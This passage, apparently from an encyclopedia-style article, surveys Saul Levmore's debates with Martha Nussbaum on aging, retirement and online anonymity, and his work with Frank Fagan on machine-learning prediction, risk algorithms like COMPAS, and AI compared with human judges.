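PSCA objected that a 21-year-old cannot sensibly commit to a retirement date nearly fifty years away. This is a fair objection to a clause in a first job, but not to one signed at 60. Nussbaum's name on the essay is surprising because she still condemned compulsory retirement in February 2018. Her byline is therefore weak evidence that she had come to share Levmore's view.

Other supporters of mandatory retirement care more about making room for the young. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, whom *MODULE 5* quotes, would accept it in principle if it reduced youth unemployment, but finds that the evidence in most sectors suggests otherwise. Samuel Moyn, a Yale professor of law and history, told Gonzalez (2026), in *Should the U.S. have a mandatory retirement age?*, that people who stay on because they don't want to retire are unfair to younger workers who want better pay and positions.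 Bidadanure's evidence does not fully rebut his claim, since a young person can have a job and still be waiting for a promotion. Levmore's argument about hiring does not depend on either claim.

### Retirement communities

The two also disagreed about retirement communities, which often offer golf and clubs and sometimes restrict visits by young people. List (2017), in *Two old friends have a lively conversation about getting old*, considered this their most vehement disagreement. Nussbaum found life in these communities "off-putting, even disgusting". She argued that a good old age includes some reflection on the past, and that these communities encourage residents to live in the present and ignore society's larger problems.

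Levmore would not want to live in a retirement community himself, but he was happy for others to enjoy it. He published "The Case for Moving to a Retirement Community" on MarketWatch in 2018, and he said on a podcast that some residents who had hardly ever taken a day off took up painting or music at 70.

In both disputes, Levmore treats people's choices as evidence of what suits them, while Nussbaum asks whether prejudice has shaped those choices. His approach is more persuasive here, because nobody has to move to a golf community to get a job. But even free choices can separate the generations. Ashton Applewhite, who campaigns against age discrimination, asked in the Los Angeles Review of Books piece *Aging Thoughtfully by Martha C. Nussbaum and Saul Levmore* why older people should not benefit from mixing with people of other ages, as they do from other kinds of diversity.

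### What reviewers said

Most reviewers liked *Aging Thoughtfully*, though several doubted that it was really a conversation. Geoffrey Scarre, in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, found the paired essays too independent of each other. He also thought the book too American, especially in Levmore's detailed treatment of Social Security and inheritance. Hawkins complained of Nussbaum's "rhetorical excess" and found some of Levmore's economic reasoning bizarre, such as his description of friendship as a kind of medium-length insurance contract. Lane, a retired philosopher who had recently moved into a retirement home, thought the book lacked passion.

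Applewhite found Levmore's case for retirement ages persuasive but was shocked by his chapter on poverty, where he wrote that needy children have stronger moral and economic claims than the elderly poor. On the podcast, Levmore said a better solution was to make Social Security at least 50 percent larger and raise the taxes that pay for it, so that people would have to save for their own old age. This would probably prevent much future poverty, but it would do much less for people who are already old and poor.

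### Anonymity on the internet

Levmore gave a lecture called "The Internet's Anonymity Problem" in 2008, and his chapter in *The Offensive Internet* has the same title. According to the review *The Offensive Internet* (2012), he and Nussbaum wrote in their introduction that the internet had turned people into "inhabitants of a small village". Villagers usually know who is spreading gossip, but an online stranger can accuse a named student of cheating, where every future employer can read it, without her knowing whom to answer or sue.

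Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations, but it deters a liar only if he thinks his victim can find him. Nussbaum made a similar point about shame. In a column by the literary scholar Stanley Fish, which Innovation Toronto reposted, she says that anonymous bloggers create a "shame-free zone" from which they can shame others. Anonymity also prevents readers from considering the source when they judge what they read.

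If anonymity is the problem, lawmakers could require websites to record their users' identities and disclose them when a court orders it. Or they could make a website liable for leaving a harmful post up after a complaint, which would give the site a reason to monitor its users, much as collateral gives a lender a reason to monitor a borrower. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely rules out this kind of liability by protecting websites from most claims over what their users post.

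There is a good argument for the protection Section 230 gives websites. A site earns almost nothing from a single post but could lose a great deal in court, so without that protection it might delete anything that drew a complaint, including a patient's true account of a careless doctor.

Identifying users raises a free speech objection. Park (2015), in *From Founding Fathers to Internet Trolls*, quotes the Supreme Court's description of anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" in *McIntyre v. Ohio*, a 1995 case about campaign leaflets. ADL's *How Can Online Anonymity Affect Hate* adds that real-name rules have little effect on harassment, because many people will harass others under their own names. This is a serious problem for the view that anonymity causes most online abuse, but less of one for a rule that lets users keep their pseudonyms in public and lets a court identify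 them after a serious wrong. A whistleblower, however, might not trust the court to protect her.

### Informants and victims

Levmore's chapter in *American Guy*, "Snitching, Whistleblowing, and 'Barn Burning'", is about loyalty in law, literature and sports. In William Faulkner's story "Barn Burning", a boy must choose between loyalty to his father, who sets fire to barns, and warning the owner of the next one. Police and courts depend on people who give such warnings, but an informant's own group may treat him as a traitor. The nurse who might accuse a surgeon in Levmore's earlier work on group liability faces the same problem.

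*Unreported Sexual Assault* (Levmore and Nussbaum, 2019) proposes rewarding people who report sexual assaults on university campuses. The article, which the law school dates to 2018, was that year's Roscoe Pound Lecture. Many offenders are repeat offenders, so a report may protect several future victims. But a victim who reports faces disbelief, months of distraction and possibly retaliation, and other students may treat her as a snitch. Levmore and Nussbaum thought that harsher penalties often do more harm than good when guilt is in doubt. They also noted that settlements usually forbid victims to speak, a problem Levmore took up separately with Fagan.

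Rewards could encourage false claims, a risk the article discusses along with protection for the accused. They may also make true claims less credible. At Bill Cosby's second trial, the defense tried, without success, to portray his accuser as a greedy extortionist, and a reward would let other defendants say the same of their accusers. If a university paid only after finding the accused responsible, fewer people would lie for the money, but every accuser would have a financial stake in the finding.

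## Work with Frank Fagan on artificial intelligence and law

While Levmore was writing about the weaknesses of regression, he was also working with Frank Fagan, a legal scholar with training in computing. They studied when lawmakers and judges should trust a computer's predictions. Their two main articles on the subject, from 2019 and 2021, are about machine learning, in which a computer derives a predictive model from data instead of following instructions written for each case.

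### How the collaboration developed

According to Fagan's *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a degree in computers in 1999 and worked in corporate finance before studying law and economics in Rotterdam and Bologna. He finished his doctorates in 2011 and an American law degree in 2013, then practiced law at the U.S. Department of Labor. His first book, *Law and the Limits of Government* (2013), compared temporary and permanent legislation. By 2015 he was applying big data to legal questions, such as when a company is responsible for the liabilities of another it has taken over, and in 2016 he published a guide to this kind of research.

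The earliest joint work that either man lists among his publications is *The Timing of Lawmaking* (2017), a collection they edited. They wrote one chapter together, on carbon taxes and other laws that take effect after a delay. Levmore's own chapters included one on interest groups and how long laws last, which is close to his earlier work on lobbying. In 2018 they published two articles in the *Cornell Law Review*, one about partly confidential settlements and the other about the end of bargaining in the digital age.

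In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues thank Levmore for his comments. They argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the program again, which nobody can do with a human manager. Neither Levmore nor Fagan explains in his curriculum vitae how they came to work together, and the dates alone don't show why they did.

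### Rules, standards and prediction

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, gets its content only when someone applies it. Drivers know what a speed limit requires, but 65 is too fast on ice and perhaps too slow on an empty highway. A standard can allow for such conditions, but a driver may not learn what it required of her until she is in court.

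Better prediction seemed likely to favor rules. If a computer can estimate the safe speed for every road, hour and type of weather, lawmakers can set a separate limit for each combination. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett went further and predicted that lawmakers would no longer need to choose between rules and standards. A machine would pick the command that fits a person's situation from a vast catalog and send it to her. They expected these "micro-directives" to be as clear as rules and as well fitted to each situation as standards. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) expected AI to move courts toward "codified justice", at the expense of discretionary moral judgment. John McGinnis, by contrast, thought computers would help standards more than rules, because they make it easier to predict how a court will apply a vague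 law (*Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, Law & Liberty).

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (2019), Fagan and Levmore argued that AI's effect on the choice between rules and standards depends on the area of law. They expected rules to prevail where measurement is easy and the future resembles the past. They thought a looser standard could be better where new variables keep appearing, because machine learning loses its advantage there. They applied this argument to bail and sentencing, and to familiar rules of corporate and contract law. For example, if a court has a good formula for predicting which defendants will miss a hearing and then starts sending reminders by text message, the formula will overstate the risk for people who used to forget the date.

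A model can also fail because of overfitting, which means it fits past data so closely that it captures chance patterns. Fagan and Levmore later gave the example of someone who records thousands of dice throws, along with the color and weight of the dice, the time and the room temperature. By chance, an orange pair thrown at 3:15 p.m. in a 64-degree room by someone with her fingers crossed comes up double six five times. A computer may then predict double six whenever those conditions recur, although the dice are fair.

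The 2019 article also introduces lawyers to reversal paradoxes, statistical patterns that reverse when someone combines groups or adds a variable. Simpson's paradox is the best-known kind. Here is an example with invented figures, showing how many released defendants in two counties committed another crime:

| | Employed | Unemployed | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
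| County 2 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

County 2 does better with both employed and unemployed defendants, but worse overall. This is because most of its defendants are unemployed, and unemployed defendants reoffend more often in both counties.

Suppose each county has its own supervision program and the state wants to require the better one everywhere. If the defendants already had their jobs when they entered the programs, the state should compare the counties separately for employed and unemployed defendants and choose County 2's program. But if County 1's program found them the jobs, separating the employed from the unemployed hides its main benefit. The figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to know how the defendants got their jobs. Accounting for another variable might reverse the result again.

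This is a good reason to distrust a rule that rests on such figures, but a weaker reason to prefer a standard. A judge who applies a standard faces the same missing variables and changing world, usually with much less data, so the standard is better only if she notices changes sooner or corrects mistakes faster. Fagan and Levmore thought a human and a machine together could do better than a machine alone, with the human overruling the machine much as judges now overrule outdated precedents.

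Levmore and Fagan were less consistent about whether machines do better than humans. In 2019 they wrote that because huge data sets are rare in law, AI "should not be expected to outperform humans". Two years later they found it unsurprising that machine learning beats a judge in prediction contests. The evidence on bail favors the later view. Kleinberg and colleagues report that an algorithm could in principle have helped New York jail 42 percent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime.

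### *State v. Loomis* and the rival algorithm

"Competing Algorithms for Law" (2021) starts with the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin accused of taking part in a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, a corrections officer gave the court a report that included a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judges could see how it had produced the score. The court sentenced him to six years in prison. He argued that using the score had denied him due process. In 2016 the state supreme court ruled against him, emphasizing that the score was only one of several factors behind his sentence.

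Fagan and Levmore came to think it would be a mistake to give defendants the algorithm and all the data behind it, although this remedy had attracted them at first. With all the data, Loomis could build his own algorithm and try one characteristic after another until he found something he shared with people who had not reoffended. They called this retrofitting. Suppose he lives on Main Street, and nobody in the data from a street with a four-letter name reoffended. He could add street names to the state's model, and his version would fit the past data better than the state's and recommend a shorter sentence.

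As a remedy, Levmore and Fagan proposed keeping some of the data in a "lockbox". The state would give algorithm developers part of its records and test their algorithms on the rest, where the street-name trick would almost surely fail. Investors already do something similar. Someone who builds a trading program from 2010–2013 prices can test it on 2014–2015 prices before using it to trade in 2016.

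For a judge who still feels that a defendant who cannot see inside COMPAS should at least see the withheld data, Fagan and Levmore proposed dividing the data into three parts. The state's expert builds an algorithm from the first part, and the state tests it on the second. The defendant then sees both parts and builds a rival algorithm, and the court compares the two on the third part, which neither side has seen. The defendant still has some advantage from working with more data, but most coincidental patterns will not recur in the third part.

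Levmore and Fagan liked the idea of a public contest best, modeled on those run by the website Kaggle. The state would publish the first part of its data and pay a prize to whoever best predicted the withheld cases. Defendants could enter, and a law school clinic could enter on behalf of someone who could not afford a statistician.

This proposal is fairly compatible with the advice of Kleinberg and colleagues, despite an apparent conflict. They wanted the law to require builders to store their training data and make it available for examination. An investigator looking for discrimination can examine the winning algorithm and its data after the contest, as long as the contestants did not see the test data beforehand.

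### Doubts about the contest

Fagan and Levmore raised several problems with their plan. Contestants could look up released offenders in news reports and guess that some are in the lockbox. Each new defendant may want a fresh test, and the parts get smaller every time the state divides the data. Wisconsin has little to divide, since only 2,379 of the prisoners it released in 2011 reoffended within three years, 840 of them violently. The withheld data also go out of date, for instance when the state starts tracking people with ankle bracelets. Someone also has to define success, since an algorithm that prevents ten thefts may be worse than one that prevents a single murder.

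The hardest problem is that the records contain no outcomes for people who stayed in prison. If judges found very tall defendants frightening and kept them locked up until old age, a company would have almost no data on how tall people behave when they get out young. It would have to assume that they behave like similar people whom judges did release, although the judges might have had good reasons for treating them differently. Fagan and Levmore called an algorithm that fills such gaps with theory "synthetic" and thought virtually every legal use would need one. Facial recognition is easier because someone can check whether the computer named the right person.

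Levmore and Fagan gave trademark law as another example. A computer can measure how closely the logo of an imagined chain called Holiday Hotels resembles Holiday Inn's, but the pixels do not show how many travelers would confuse the two.

A contest does little to solve this problem because the lockbox also contains outcomes only for people whom judges released. An algorithm can win and still be badly wrong about those they did not release.

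The article extends the argument to college admissions and hiring. An applicant might notice that several of a university's best students once worked at a car wash, as she did, and offer an algorithm that favors applicants with car-wash experience. The university could test her claim on withheld data. Hiring a chief executive or a professor usually involves too few cases for such a test. If a law school's two best professors both went to Columbia, joined at 30 and vacationed in France, that is no reason to interview only people who fit the description.

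### The judge's power to overrule

Fagan and Levmore suspected that courts would choose a simpler approach in the near future, in which a judge decides when to overrule the prediction. When Fagan presented the article in January 2021, he expected the combined strengths of algorithms and human judges to guide innovation in law, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Competing Algorithms for Law* (2021).

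Their example is a 63-year-old defendant with a badly injured knee. The algorithm may have no data on anyone like him and may rate him as dangerous because of his record, but a judge can see why he is unlikely to rob anyone. A judge could also screen a defendant's rival algorithm. She might reject one that uses the number of symbols in his street address, but accept one that counts church attendance or caring for his children, because she can see why those might matter.

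This relies heavily on plausible explanations, and a good lawyer can find one for almost any variable that helps her client. Later in the same article, Fagan and Levmore favor theories that people developed without first seeing the evidence. Yet they would let a judge accept a theory that the defendant invented after building his algorithm. Church attendance is common enough to test on withheld data, which would be a better check than a judge's sense of what is plausible. The knee injury may be too rare to test, so it is a much better case for human judgment.

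A judge may be reluctant to overrule an algorithm even when she is free to do so. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a lenient recommendation protects a judge's reputation if someone she releases commits a violent crime. If so, she has less protection when she releases someone against the algorithm's advice, and she may overrule it least often when it is too harsh.

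The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) calls for a moratorium that would rule out using AI to decide who stays in jail before trial, though it accepts uses such as summarizing case notes. Fagan and Levmore deliberately set aside the ethical and constitutional questions, so their proposals improve the practice without showing that it is justified.

### After large language models

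Both articles appeared before large language models entered legal work. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text and can read a case file and write an opinion. Part of the 2021 argument is now out of date. Fagan and Levmore wrote that a human judge, unlike the machine learning of the time, could reason about causes. A current language model can explain why a defendant's bad knee matters without data from thousands of defendants with bad knees. But it cannot learn from text how people who stayed in prison would have behaved if released.

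In 2025 Eric Posner, a colleague of Levmore's at Chicago, and Shivam Saran released a study directly comparing ChatGPT with human judges. They gave ChatGPT a war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had tested on federal judges in a study published in 2016. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how well precedent supported the decision under review. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, legally irrelevant factors swayed the judges more easily than they swayed the AI.

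The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports that Posner discussed this result and a newer one in an April 2026 lecture. In the newer experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

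These experiments make it hard to argue that judges are generally better than computers at applying law. But they did not test the ability that Fagan and Levmore doubted most, because the models did not have to predict anyone's behavior and the world did not change between training and test. The judges also did not work with the AI, so the experiments can't show whether the two together would do better than either alone.

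Posner did not conclude that AI should replace judges. He pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are what produce its decisions. If judges can overrule the machine, sympathy can again affect the outcome. That is valuable if sympathy is sometimes part of good judgment and harmful if it is a mistake, and the experiments cannot settle which view is right.

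Posner cited surveys in which a majority of federal judges reported using AI tools. *The Art of Judging in the Era of AI*, a September 2026 commentary in the Daily Journal, warns of "discretion flattening", a risk even when the AI makes no error. If many judges ask the same model a question with more than one defensible answer, such as what is reasonable, a standard might come to work like a rule that no legislature wrote.

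### Later work

Fagan has continued to write about AI. In *The Un-Modeled World*, Fagan (2022) argued that machine learning needs detectable patterns and a fairly stable setting. He imagined the go champion Ke Jie changing the game's rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board. Ke would easily beat AlphaGo until the program had retrained. Fagan expected computers to spread easily through static areas of law and to struggle where people keep innovating. According to South Texas College of Law Houston's *Frank Fagan*, he now works on containing AI systems and on the governance of training data.

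Levmore seems to have moved on to other subjects. None of the later titles on the University of Chicago list of his publications mentions AI, though he may discuss it under other titles. In 2023 he and Fagan published an article on SPACs, companies that raise money from investors and then look for a business to buy.

They also edited the *Research Handbook on Law and Time* (2025). One of Levmore's two chapters is about modest instability in law, religions and universities, and the other is about paying people for time lost to strikes and traffic jams. In *Predictability and Adaptation in Law and other Markets* (2024), a working paper for the handbook, Levmore weighs the value of predictable law against the value of change. The 2019 article covered a similar tradeoff in its discussion of how fast the world must change before a standard is better than a rule. His forthcoming book with Farnsworth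 returns to reversal paradoxes.
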